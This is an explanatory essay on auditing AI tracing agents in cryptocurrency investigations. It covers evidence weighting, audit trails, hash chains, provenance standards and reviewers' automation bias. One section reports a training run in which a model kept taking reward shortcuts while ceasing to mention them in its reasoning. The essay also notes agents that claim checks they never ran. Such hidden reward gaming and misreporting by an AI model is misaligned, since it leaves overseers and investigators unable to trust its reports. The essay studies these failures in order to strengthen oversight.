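The jump from 5 to 71 percent depends on the second report being independent. If it only repeats the tag behind the first report, it would flag Marsh whether or not he was guilty, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5 percent. Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues (2019) warn in *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* that false or planted tags can cast suspicion on innocent people and even lead to wrongful convictions.

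Usually the investigator doesn't know whether a database copied a tag. Even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the second report:

| Chance that the second report copied the first | Likelihood ratio it adds | Probability that Marsh is the launderer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 50 | 71 percent |
| 10 percent | 5 | 20 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 7 percent |
| 100 percent | 1 | 5 percent |

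The effect is large because an independent report would rarely flag the same innocent person by accident. If Marsh is innocent and both reports name him, copying is much more likely than two independent errors. Tracing the source of the second tag may therefore be more useful than obtaining a third report.

Asking another language model to check the work may not catch an error, because both models can make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more closely correlated.

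Agreement across repeated runs of one model is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers to each question from GPT-4.1, an older model. In a set of hard science questions, the majority answer was wrong for 48 percent of the questions on which at least 80 percent of the answers agreed.

Combining models that differ in how they write, as well as in who sells them, makes majority votes slightly more accurate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models constructed their answers to everyday prompts. Majority votes by groups of five dissimilar models gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes by other equally capable groups. Most of the tests used exam-style questions, and none involved tracing, where even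 very different models may rely on the same false label from one vendor.

### A lead that produces its own confirmation

After the agent names Marsh, police search his phone and find an exchange app and messages about the price of bitcoin. These findings add little to the case against him because most customers of Exchange X would have the same things on their phones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If the police had found the private key to address A, the ratio would be very large, regardless of what prompted the search.

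The agent's lead can also come back as what looks like new evidence. Suppose an officer, relying only on the agent's report, tags Marsh's deposit address as "ransomware suspect" in a shared database. A month later, another agent finds the tag and reports that an outside source links the address to ransomware, although the tag contains no new information. Comparing the dates of the tag and the lead would reveal the problem, if the database keeps dates.

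A reviewer who looks only for support will often find it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to judge whether other agents had repaired faulty software. The reviewing agents tended to note what looked right and rarely tried to prove the repair wrong. One gave a faulty repair an 85 percent chance of success. An agent told to look for problems instead found what was missing from the repair and put its chance of success at 25 percent.

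When an agent searches a whole ledger and returns one suspect, the match may be accidental, a problem courts already know from DNA databases. In 2008, police identified John Puckett by comparing DNA from a 1972 crime with 338,000 profiles. The prosecution's expert said that about 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men would match. The defence expert multiplied that figure by the size of the database and calculated about a one in three chance that somebody in it would match by accident.

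Critics of this calculation argue that the search also excluded everybody else in the database. If a database contained everyone in the world, a single match would be almost conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours this view, but adds that guilt may still be less probable than in an ordinary case, because there is often no other evidence. The critics' argument is weaker for tracing agents because, unlike a DNA search, which compares every profile, an agent that stops with half its queries unused has not excluded the people in the branches it never opened.

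### Whether to use numbers at all

Admittedly, most of these probabilities are guesses. Cuellar discusses a murder case in which a zipper pull from the suspect's yard matched the victim's jacket. A shop had ordered 5 million such zippers for the state. To calculate a likelihood ratio, she had to guess how many other zippers there were. She guessed 100 times as many, which gave a ratio of 101, but a guess of 10 times as many would have given 11. An investigator would also have to guess about the swap match unless she could count the other payouts that would have fitted.

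Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, also object to giving a court one expert's ratio as if it were a measurement. They argue that Bayesian decision theory applies to a person's own decisions and does not justify substituting an expert's number for the judgment of a judge or juror. They say any ratio an expert presents needs an assessment of its uncertainty.

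An agent's confidence score cannot replace a measured probability. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, agents running on Gemini 3 Pro predicted an average success rate of 77 percent, but the true rate was 22 percent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate, although the scores were useful for ranking. An investigator could use the scores to decide which link to check first, but should not copy a figure such as "94 percent confidence" into a sworn statement.

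One alternative is a verbal scale. According to Cuellar, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes calls a likelihood ratio of 50 "moderate" support, 500 "moderately strong" and 5,000 "strong". Words avoid false precision, and many people find ratios hard to understand. But a juror who hears "moderate support" may think Marsh is moderately likely to be guilty, when the probability in the example is only 5 percent. The choice of words also depends on the same uncertain ratio.

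Using numbers lets other people test the assumptions behind them. If the investigator is unsure whether the report's ratio is 10 or 200, she can try both. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability that Marsh is the launderer is 1 percent if the ratio is 10 and 17 percent if it is 200, so the report alone can't justify an arrest in either case.

Experts disagree about who should do the final calculation. Fröwis and colleagues want investigators to explain which conclusions follow from a trace and how probable each one is. Cuellar wants the expert to report only the likelihood ratio, because the prior odds depend on the rest of the case, which is for the judge or jury to assess.

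An investigator can explain what a link depends on even when nobody can defend a probability for it. Deuber and colleagues list critical questions for each kind of inference. For a cluster, they ask how the software made the link, why anyone considers it reliable, and whether a person could establish the link without the software. If the vendor will not answer, the investigator can report the link as unverified instead of giving it a probability of 0.95.

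## Records that let a reviewer check each step

Someone who questions a link in the chain months later can check it only if the investigator or her software recorded how it was established. An audit trail is the record, in order, of what an agent retrieved, did and concluded. Even a very long one can be of little use. If an agent made 400 queries and then reported that two addresses have the same owner, a reviewer needs to know which of the 400 results support that claim and what rule the agent applied to them.

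### The clustering step, written down

A good record makes heavy use of hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one, so a reviewer can check whether a file has changed without comparing it line by line.

In the ransom case, software put address A, which received the ransom, in the same cluster as address B, which paid 6 bitcoin to the swap service. Suppose A and B never funded a transaction together, but A once funded one with address F, and F later funded another with B. The table below shows what a record of this step could look like. The details are invented, and a real record would give every address, identifier and hash in full.

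| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | One party controls both A and B |
| Kind of claim | Inference |
| Supporting records | Transaction T1, funded by A, F and three other addresses; transaction T2, funded by F and B; the block number of each |
| Hashes | SHA-256 hash of each query result, exactly as the agent received it |
| Queries | "List transactions funded by A", 3 November 2026, 09:14; the same for F, 09:15 |
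| Rule | Co-spend heuristic, applied to T1 and then T2; no guesses about change |
| Software | Versions and settings of the clustering program, the harness and the language model |
| State of the ledger | Bitcoin, with the hash of the latest block the program had read |
| Cluster | Hash of the list of all 80 addresses |
| Alternatives considered | CoinJoin: neither transaction has several equal outputs. PayJoin: possible for T2. Shared key or custody: no label ties A, F or B to an exchange, but the labels are incomplete |
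| Omissions | The other 77 addresses, which this claim does not need; a second link between A and B that depends on a guess about change |
| Status | Supported for A and F, open for F and B |
| Approval | The investigator's name, the time, and which records she opened herself |

The entry about alternatives shows a reviewer that the link between A and B is weak because it depends on one transaction, T2. If T2 was a PayJoin, the criminals may have owned F and bought something from the owner of B, who later sent his own money to the swap service. Everything after that point in the trace, including the account in Daniel Marsh's name, would then concern a stranger's money. A reviewer given only a cluster number could not see this possibility.

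Several of these fields come from TRM Labs, which tells analysts to document the clustering method, the reasons for including or excluding addresses, the platform version and any decision to overrule the software. Before a freeze or a referral to the police, it also wants them to confirm the flow of money directly from ledger data, not from the platform's summary. The whole file passes its test if a second analyst, using the same data and method, would reach the same conclusion. A file that goes straight from "platform flagged high risk" to a recommendation fails, even if the flag was correct.

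A second analyst also needs the same version of the cluster, which may have grown from 80 addresses to 95 by the time Marsh's lawyer asks about it. Fröwis and colleagues propose checking this with a cluster hash. A program sorts the addresses, joins them into one text and computes its hash. If two tools produce the same hash, they have found the same set of addresses, but the match does not show whether those addresses belong together.

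If the clustering program is deterministic, an analyst who has the block hash, the software version and the settings can reproduce the cluster exactly. She cannot expect to reproduce the agent's work exactly, because a language model may generate different queries the next time. But she can repeat the saved queries and apply the saved rule to the results, which is enough to test this step. Recording the model's version also lets police find the other cases in which they used it if it turns out to have a fault.

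The harness should record what the agent left out, because the model's own account may omit things it lost track of or missed. A program can compare the addresses that the queries returned with those the agent opened and list the ones it did not open.

### Why a correct guess is not a finding

Evidence binding means recording a link from a stated finding to the exact record that supports it. Agents often cite their sources with short labels such as "in-3", which provide this link only if the software also saved which record each label stood for.

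Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that information is missing in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*. They used saved logs from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents carry out tasks at a simulated bank. The agents had been asked to explain each action before taking it and to list the labels of the inputs they relied on. Two other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the logs as a forensic examiner might and tried to trace a particular value to its source.

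In one case, an agent opened a bill containing an account number, sent money to that account, and cited the label in-3. A reader can see from the tool log that the number appeared in the bill, but must also check whether in-3 refers to that bill. One version of the evidence included a table saying that it did, and the researchers removed this table from the other version.

The calculation itself is simple. Let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* the labels the agent cited, and *m* the table that converts labels into records. The records that contain the value and that the agent also cited are:

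*H* ∩ *m*(*B*)

The symbol ∩ means "keep only what is in both sets". Without *m*, a reader can find *H* but usually cannot complete the calculation, and the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient.

Of the 64 cases, 28 required the table. The other 36 could be answered without it, for example because the agent had not listed any sources. The next table gives the results for the 28.

| Reader's answer | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table | Luna, no table | Luna, with table |
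|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct source, supported by the evidence | 0 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| Correctly answered "insufficient evidence" | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Named a source without support | 26 | 4 | 21 | 5 |
| Unsupported, but matched the full record | 22 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The last row counts some of the same answers as the row above it. Luna's two remaining answers with the table were wrong in other ways.

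Without the table, Sonnet named a source it could not have known in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those guesses were right. In all 64 cases it also found every earlier record that contained the value, so its mistake was to treat a likely source as a cited one.

Counting Sonnet's 22 correct guesses as failures is reasonable, because nothing in the evidence distinguished them from its four wrong ones. An investigator or defence lawyer with only those logs could not have picked out the four. If Sonnet had answered "insufficient evidence", the investigator would at least have known what to look for. The guesses may also have been fairly easy, because a simulated banking task involves few records. A reader would have far more records to confuse if an agent had fetched hundreds of transfers, many for similar amounts.

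Adding the table slightly increased how often the answers matched the full record, from 46 to 49 of the 64 cases for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna. The number of answers that the available evidence justified rose more, from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. In the case of the bill, Sonnet gave the same answer with and without the table, but anyone checking it needed the table. A vendor that tested its agent only for correct answers would see little reason to save the table.

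A second model would have been a poor check. In 11 cases without the table, Sonnet and Luna made the same unsupported guess and it happened to be right, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation. An ordinary program that matched text and looked up labels found the answer wherever the evidence allowed one and correctly reported insufficient evidence in the other 28 cases. Even with the table, each model got 15 of the 64 cases wrong. For checks of this kind, as with the ABF-Bench verifier, an investigator should prefer the program.

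Yun and colleagues removed the tables deliberately, so their results don't show how often real systems fail to save them. The cases came from 13 tasks at one imaginary bank, and no investigators took part. The study also doesn't establish whether a cited record influenced the agent. The table proves that the agent cited the bill, but the agent could have taken the account number from somewhere else.

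### PROV and CASE

If each tool keeps its records in its own format, a reviewer has to learn a new format for every case, and software cannot follow a chain from one tool to the next. Two published data models address this by giving the parts of a record standard names.

PROV-DM, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes the history of any piece of data with three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a transaction or a report. An activity is something that happens to entities, such as a search. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. Standard relations connect them. In the ransom case, the clustering run is an activity that used T1 and T2 and generated the cluster. The tracing program carried it out on behalf of the investigator.

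A reviewer can follow these relations backwards from the name "Daniel Marsh" to the ledger entries. If a vendor admits that its label for address D was wrong, police can follow the relations forwards to find every conclusion derived from that label, including those in other people's cases.

CASE (Cyber-investigation Analysis Standard Expression) is a similar model designed for investigations. It describes digital traces, how they are related and what investigators did with them. Fröwis and colleagues found that it already covered most of what a tracing record needs, though they had to add a category for attribution tags. In their sample record, an investigator spends an hour on 11 October 2018 collecting tags by hand in a web browser. He labels one Bitcoin address "Internet Archive", and the label comes with a hash, a digital signature and a link to its source, the archive's donation page.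 A second sample describes a cluster and gives the program, rule, currency, latest block hash, and start and end times.

They also want tools to choose categories from a fixed list. If one officer types "Web Crawl" and another "webcrawl", a program meant to reject automatically collected tags may miss half of them. Web pages disappear, so the investigator should save a copy along with the address.

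These fields are part of a list of seven requirements for cryptocurrency evidence, which Fröwis and colleagues derived by comparing criminal procedure, data protection law and forensic guidelines from several countries. Their data-sharing model is designed to help police forces meet these requirements when exchanging tags and clusters.

| Requirement | What it demands of a trace |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | A legal basis for using the data, and a human decision that is more than a formality |
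| Authenticity and integrity | Block hash, cluster hash, and the source, creator and signature of every tag |
| Reliability | Tests of the method against ground truth, regular review of its assumptions, and a detailed log of how the investigator used the tool |
| Qualification | Certified training for whoever ran the trace |
| Verifiability | Enough saved data for someone else to repeat the work |
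| Chain of evidence | A plain statement of what follows from the trace, how probable it is and what else could explain it |
| Right to inspect | A description of the rules, the sources and the searches that the defence can examine |

An audit trail cannot meet all of these requirements by itself. It can show that the investigator used a method the way researchers tested it, but it cannot provide a legal basis or officer training, and researchers have to test the method's reliability outside the case.

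### Identifiers and chained hashes

Data from a phone needs its own locators, because there is no public ledger in which to look it up. Khatiwala and colleagues gave every row they extracted from the competition phone an identifier, built like this:

first 8 characters of SHA-256(device ID + file path + database name) + table name + row number

Row 42 of the messages table in a WhatsApp database, for example, had the identifier 788492af_messages_42. Every item the language model extracted kept its row's identifier, so a reviewer could trace the altered "heisenbergcarro" address back to row 114 of a Snapchat table and see the original spelling.

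Khatiwala and colleagues write that the scheme ensures data integrity, but the formula uses only the row's location, not its content. If somebody changed a message in row 42, the identifier would stay the same. To detect the change, an investigator also needs a hash of the row itself, taken when police first copied the phone. The scheme also keeps only eight characters of its own hash, which creates a smaller risk. Among the 2,864 databases in this study, the chance that at least two would share the same eight characters is about one in a thousand. Storing the whole hash would remove that risk and take little extra storage.

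Separate hashes protect separate entries, but someone could still delete an entry together with its hash. Chained hashes prevent this by making each one depend on all the entries before it:

new hash = SHA-256(new entry + previous hash)

If an officer changes the record of the clustering step after Marsh's arrest to show that a PayJoin was ruled out, the hashes of that entry and every later one will no longer match. Blockchains use the same method to link their blocks.

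An officer who controls the whole log could make the change and then recalculate every later hash. The agency therefore has to give the latest hash to somebody outside its control at regular intervals. Fröwis and colleagues suggest trusted time stamps, for which an independent service signs a hash together with the date and time. Any later version of the log would have to match the signed hash. The choice of hash function matters too. Their sample records from 2019 use MD5, although researchers had shown in 2004 how to create two different files with the same MD5 hash.

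A hash chain cannot reveal an error that was there when the entry was made. If the vendor's database had assigned address D to the wrong exchange on the day of the search, the chain would preserve the wrong label and every hash would match. The hashes would also match if the agent had never requested the page of results that would have cleared Marsh. A reviewer can check a ledger entry against one of many independent copies, but there may be no other copy of a vendor's label, so she has to ask where it came from.

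### Questions for each kind of inference

Argumentation schemes help a reviewer look for errors of this kind. A scheme lists the premises and conclusion of a common pattern of reasoning, along with critical questions about how the reasoning can fail. Deuber and colleagues wrote schemes for the inferences in a Bitcoin trace so that lawyers and judges could question them without being experts.

In the scheme for co-spending, the premises are that a transaction has several input addresses and that a certain party controls some of them. The conclusion is that the party controls them all. A reviewer has to answer four questions:

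1. Could the transaction be a CoinJoin?
2. Could somebody else share the party's secret keys and so control some or all of the inputs?
3. Which of the input addresses does the party control, and what is the evidence for that?
4. Does anything else indicate that the party controls the other inputs?

The first question matters in practice. Fröwis and colleagues applied the plain co-spend heuristic to the Bitcoin ledger up to April 2018 and got about 40 million clusters. About 2 percent of them (723,247) contained at least one apparent CoinJoin, and larger clusters were affected more. Wallet makers have since built CoinJoins into ordinary software, so the share may have risen. For T2 in the ransom case, a reviewer should ask the same question about PayJoins.

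Answering the third question reveals a dependency that is easy to miss. The evidence that the criminals control F, one of the two addresses that funded T2, is an inference from T1, so if T1 turns out to be a joint transaction, the link through T2 fails too. The answer to the fourth question could still support the link, for example if police found the keys to both F and B on one laptop.

The swap match needs different questions, which come from a general scheme called the argument from abductive inference. In this scheme, someone accepts an explanation because it fits the facts better than any other. The critical questions include how much better the explanation is than its rivals and how thoroughly rivals were searched for. An agent that stopped at the first payout of about the right size cannot answer either question well. For the last step, from an address to a crime, Deuber and colleagues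 ask whether somebody else could have controlled the address at the time of the offence. The answer might clear Marsh even if the trace contains no errors.

Deuber and colleagues tried the schemes on the Wall Street Market case. One link held up well. An administrator of the market used the same public encryption key as a user of Hansa Market, and police had seized the data of both markets, so anyone with access to it can compare the keys. The tracing steps were much harder to assess. In the criminal complaint, the US postal investigators did not explain their "de-mixing", name the tracing company or give the Bitcoin addresses. Deuber and colleagues had to guess which heuristics the software used before they could ask any questions. The investigators wrote that it had proved reliable in numerous unrelated investigations, but the researchers point out that a good record in other cases does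 not exclude a false positive in this one.

The schemes are useful only if the answers are reliable. A language model could write four fluent answers for T2 without having looked at the transaction, so each answer should cite a record and be bound to it in the same way as any other finding. Deuber and colleagues demonstrated their questions on a single case and did not test whether reviewers who use them catch more mistakes.

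### The model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. They generate this text in the same way as the rest of their output, and it may leave out what really led to a decision. Reviewers may be tempted to use it as an audit trail because it is in plain English, follows the order of the work and seems to explain why the agent chose each step.

In October 2026, Google reported that during a training run it had mistakenly applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score without doing the task properly. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning shortcuts, even if it kept taking them.

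Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that the use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 percent during the run. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent, so someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

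In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The affected run was small, did not contribute to any released model, and did not involve tracing money, so the 36.4 percent figure cannot be used as an error rate for a tracing agent. The run does show that a model's reasoning can begin to omit more shortcuts without any sign of this in the text. Even at the start, before the penalty had much effect, the model failed to mention about one shortcut in nine.

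At the swap, a tracing agent should compare all the payouts within the nine minutes, but it might accept the first that fits. It might still write in its reasoning, "I compared the other payouts and found no better match." A reviewer can check that claim against the tool log, because the harness records each query when it happens. If the log contains no query for the other payouts, the agent did not make the comparison.

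The banking study gave no evidence that the agent's explanations helped readers either. In an earlier part of the study, Yun and colleagues gave the same two models the tool log, with and without the agent's own account of its actions. Luna found all the earlier records containing the value in 60 of 64 cases with the log alone, and in 55 with the account added. Sonnet's score went from 64 to 63. These differences are too small to prove that the account did harm.

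Investigators should still keep the written reasoning. It can reveal a mistake that the log does not, such as confusing two addresses, and it may help a reviewer decide which step to check first. It belongs in the file under a heading that identifies it as model-generated text, separate from the harness's records.

### What current systems leave out

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording what agents do, including 26 benchmarks and datasets. It distinguishes what influenced an agent from what supports its conclusion. For example, a high risk score might lead an agent to look at address D, but it is not evidence that Exchange X owns D. Mixing the two in an audit trail makes a chain look better supported than it is, but if the trail keeps only the supporting evidence, a reviewer can't see why the agent looked at D and ignored another address.

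The review found three gaps. Few systems use records this detailed for more than one purpose, such as checking claims, finding the cause of errors and preventing unsafe actions. None of the benchmarks tests the complete chain from the first input to the final claim, so a buyer cannot compare products on it. Few works report any protection, such as hash chains, against later changes to the record. This last gap is the most serious for a court case, because one side holds the log and the other has reason to distrust it.

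Wang and colleagues also want each recorded relation to include a note on how it was produced. A relation that the harness logged during the run deserves more trust than one that a language model suggested afterwards, even if the two look identical on a graph.

The review is not exhaustive, so a system that protects its logs properly may exist without appearing in it. The researchers started from 15 works and followed citations, and nobody outside the team checked their classifications. Seventeen of the 71 works, many of them in the areas with the widest gaps, had not been peer reviewed.

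### How much to keep, and who may see it

A complete log contains every query, result and version number, along with all the model's text. A reviewer needs all of this to detect omissions and citations to records the agent never opened. But a single trace can involve hundreds of queries, some returning thousands of transfers, and a lawyer with a week to prepare cannot read them all. A short summary is readable, but whoever writes it decides what to leave out, and if the agent writes it, the reviewer is again relying on the model's account.

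The investigator can combine the two by keeping the full log and preparing a one-page record for each step, like the one for the cluster, in which every entry points to a place in the log. A program should generate those pointers. Yun and colleagues add that any shortened version should state which fields are missing, so that a reader does not mistake a removed record for one that never existed. TRM Labs would demand more detail as a case approaches legal action, which is sensible for the written explanations. The raw log, however, has to be complete from the first query, because nobody knows then which cases will reach a court. Even where laws such as the EU AI Act require logs, people still need a version they can read.

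Full logs can also contain data about people unconnected to the case. The search for Marsh may have returned transfers by dozens of the swap service's other customers. Fröwis and colleagues note that data protection law requires police to limit how much personal data they hold and for how long. Deleting those transfers early would protect the customers' privacy, but one of them might be the payout that clears Marsh. It would be better to restrict access to the full log and delete it after the case and any appeals are over. Git, a widely used tool for tracking changes to files, can hash and sign shared tags, but it is poor at limiting individual users to particular records. Europol's SIENA network was built for police and has such controls.

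Secrecy is hard to reconcile with a useful audit trail. A defendant needs to know how the police found him to challenge their method. Police worry that criminals will learn to evade a method once it is public, and vendors want to protect their trade secrets. Fröwis and colleagues do not think the law has settled this conflict. As a compromise, they suggest that the defence might receive an exact description of what the software does and how the investigator used it, instead of the source code, which would not reveal the investigator's mistakes anyway. They would still require disclosure of the heuristics, the probability of the results, and the source and reliability of every label.

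Hashes can help when part of a record has to stay secret. The agency could withhold the source of a label but give the defence a hash of that source. If a judge later examines the source in private, the judge can use the hash to check that nobody has replaced it since. The agency should add a long random number to the source before hashing it, because otherwise someone could discover a short entry, such as an informant's name, by hashing likely names until one matched.

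This would protect the record from tampering but would not let the defence check the label. In the banking study, the same answer could be supported or unsupported depending on which records the reader had. A judge who has seen the secret source may be able to treat the link between D and Exchange X as supported, but the version that goes to Marsh's lawyer should mark it as unresolved.

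## How people review a machine's finding

A complete log lets a reviewer find a wrong link, but only if she opens the records and is willing to disagree with the agent. Psychologists have studied how well people do this, mainly by asking them whether two photographs show the same person. The researchers know the right answer, and the task resembles parts of a trace, where a reviewer also has to decide whether two things belong together.

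### Automation bias and related errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. In the ransom case, a reviewer would show this bias if she accepted the swap match because the agent reported it, without opening the list of other payouts.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and overvalue evidence that fits an existing belief. It can occur without any machine. If a neighbour's tip has convinced the reviewer that Daniel Marsh is a criminal, she may read an ambiguous login record as proof.

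Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype. A reviewer might check the swap match carefully when it leads to a retired teacher, but accept the same match when it leads to a young man from a country she associates with cybercrime. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* describes three experiments in which Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence and automation bias separately. In one, participants relied more on a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. An algorithm's predictions had much the same influence as a human expert's, so the effect was not automation bias.

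People can also trust machines too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. The paper reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance. A trace with hundreds of queries is complex, and a request to freeze stolen funds is urgent, so overreliance is probably the greater danger here.

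These errors need different remedies. Hiding the agent's answer can prevent automation bias, but a reviewer who knows Marsh's name and background can still be unfair to him.

### A label that lowers the bar

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 paid volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and excluded 33 people who had failed a simple check. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite label, so the labels contained no useful information.

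| Label | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 percent | 70 percent |
| "Same person" | 25 percent | 72 percent |
| "Different people" | 17 percent | 66 percent |

For every 100 pairs of different people, the "same person" label produced eight more false matches than the "different people" label did.

The label might have distracted the volunteers from the faces, or it might have changed how much similarity they wanted to see before they answered "same". Howard and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that people recognise and *F* the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly call the same. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Then:

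sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart, and a lower criterion means they accept weaker evidence for a match. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same person" label and 1.38 with the other, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion fell from 0.27 to 0.05, a change larger than the margin of error. The volunteers could still see the differences between the faces, but they accepted less similarity as a match. If reviewers of traces behave the same way, telling them to concentrate harder will not help much.

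Human and computer labels influenced the volunteers equally, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18 percent) than a computer's (8 percent).

### Wrong answers kept and right ones overruled

In five experiments, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people help from a face recognition program that was more than 90 percent accurate, and told them its exact accuracy. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Most people did better with the program than without it, but the average person using it did far worse than the program alone. People missed its errors and overruled many of its correct answers.

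Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recorded both mistakes as they happened. Their 129 volunteers saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each and first answered "same" or "different" on their own. They then saw a simulated program's answer and could change theirs without seeing the faces again. The program was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3 percent, and the volunteers knew this figure.

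People's accuracy rose from 65.3 percent to 78.9 percent with the program's advice. The changes that Hua and colleagues report add up to 1,513 wrong answers that people corrected because of the advice and 138 right answers that they abandoned. Anyone who had copied the program's answers would have scored 92.3 percent.

On the six pairs the program got wrong, the only ones where a human check can help, the volunteers were less accurate after seeing its answer. Their accuracy fell by 31 percent of its initial level when they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45 percent when they had seen them for two or five seconds. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, and the program made only two errors at each limit.

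Police still have reason to keep a human reviewer, because nobody knows whether an agent's accuracy on a live trace is 92.3 percent. An investigator can also fetch new evidence, which the volunteers could not do. She may be no better than the agent at picking a payout by value and timing, but she can ask the swap service for its records.

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed about 25 percent of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50 percent when only a tenth were. Other researchers have seen the same effect in professionals. Reviewers may therefore miss more of an agent's errors, proportionally, if the agent seldom makes them.

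In their experiments, Mueller and colleagues used 160 pairs of faces, 10 percent of them mismatches, and a program that got every pair right. No participant did as well. One group of 54 people saw the program's similarity scores, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The groups were equally accurate, but the people who saw only the verdict leaned towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. An agent that writes only "matched to address E" gives its reader the same kind of bare verdict. If it also gave the number of other payouts that would have fitted, the reader could see how close the decision was.

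### Confidence scores and criminal records

Police who search for a face in a database usually get a list of candidates, often with a score and some personal details for each. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested how this added information affects the choice. For each of two robberies, 149 online volunteers compared a picture of the robber with three candidates. Each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score in one task and a randomly assigned biographical detail in the other. All the candidates were presumably innocent lookalikes, so the correct answer was always that none of them was the robber.

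| Detail attached at random | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5 percent |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8 percent |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6 percent |
| Earlier convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2 percent |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2 percent |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6 percent |

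A higher score led people to rate a face as more like the robber's, but it did not change whom they picked. Its effect on the ratings was medium-sized (partial eta squared of 0.10, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that the scores account for). The criminal record had only a small effect on the ratings, yet the man with the record received about half of the accusations, an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

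Race may explain the difference between the two tasks, so the results don't establish that stories sway people more than numbers. The score task used only White faces, the biography task used only Black faces, and most volunteers were White. Many people also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had just read.

The error rate is worrying even without the extras. Seventy-four percent of the volunteers accused one of the three innocent men in the score task, and 57 percent did in the biography task.

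If a reviewer lets Marsh's earlier fraud conviction persuade her that the swap match is good, the court may count the conviction twice, once as evidence in its own right and once through her judgment of the match. Stewart and Kukucka raise this danger for forensic evidence in general.

### Advice that was wrong half the time

In the February 2026 paper *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 online volunteers whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction attributed to either AI or humans, and only half the predictions were correct. Accuracy was 66 percent with "AI" guidance and 67 percent with "human" guidance, close to the 67 percent in an earlier experiment without guidance.

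Volunteers agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues take this as a sign that the volunteers used the guidance strategically, following it when it was right. But someone who is right 67 percent of the time and never reads the guidance would agree with about 27 of the correct predictions and 13 of the wrong ones. By that comparison, the guidance led volunteers to about four more right answers and four more wrong ones, which cancelled out. Volunteers who said they had not used the guidance agreed with 29.6 correct predictions and 14 wrong ones.

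Among people who received "AI" guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Each extra point on a five-point attitude scale was associated with a drop of 0.19 in sensitivity, from an average of 0.87. Trust in other people showed no such association among those who received "human" guidance. The AI result is a correlation and appeared on only one of the two attitude scales, so an agency shouldn't choose its reviewers by asking how they feel about AI.

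### Volunteers and working examiners

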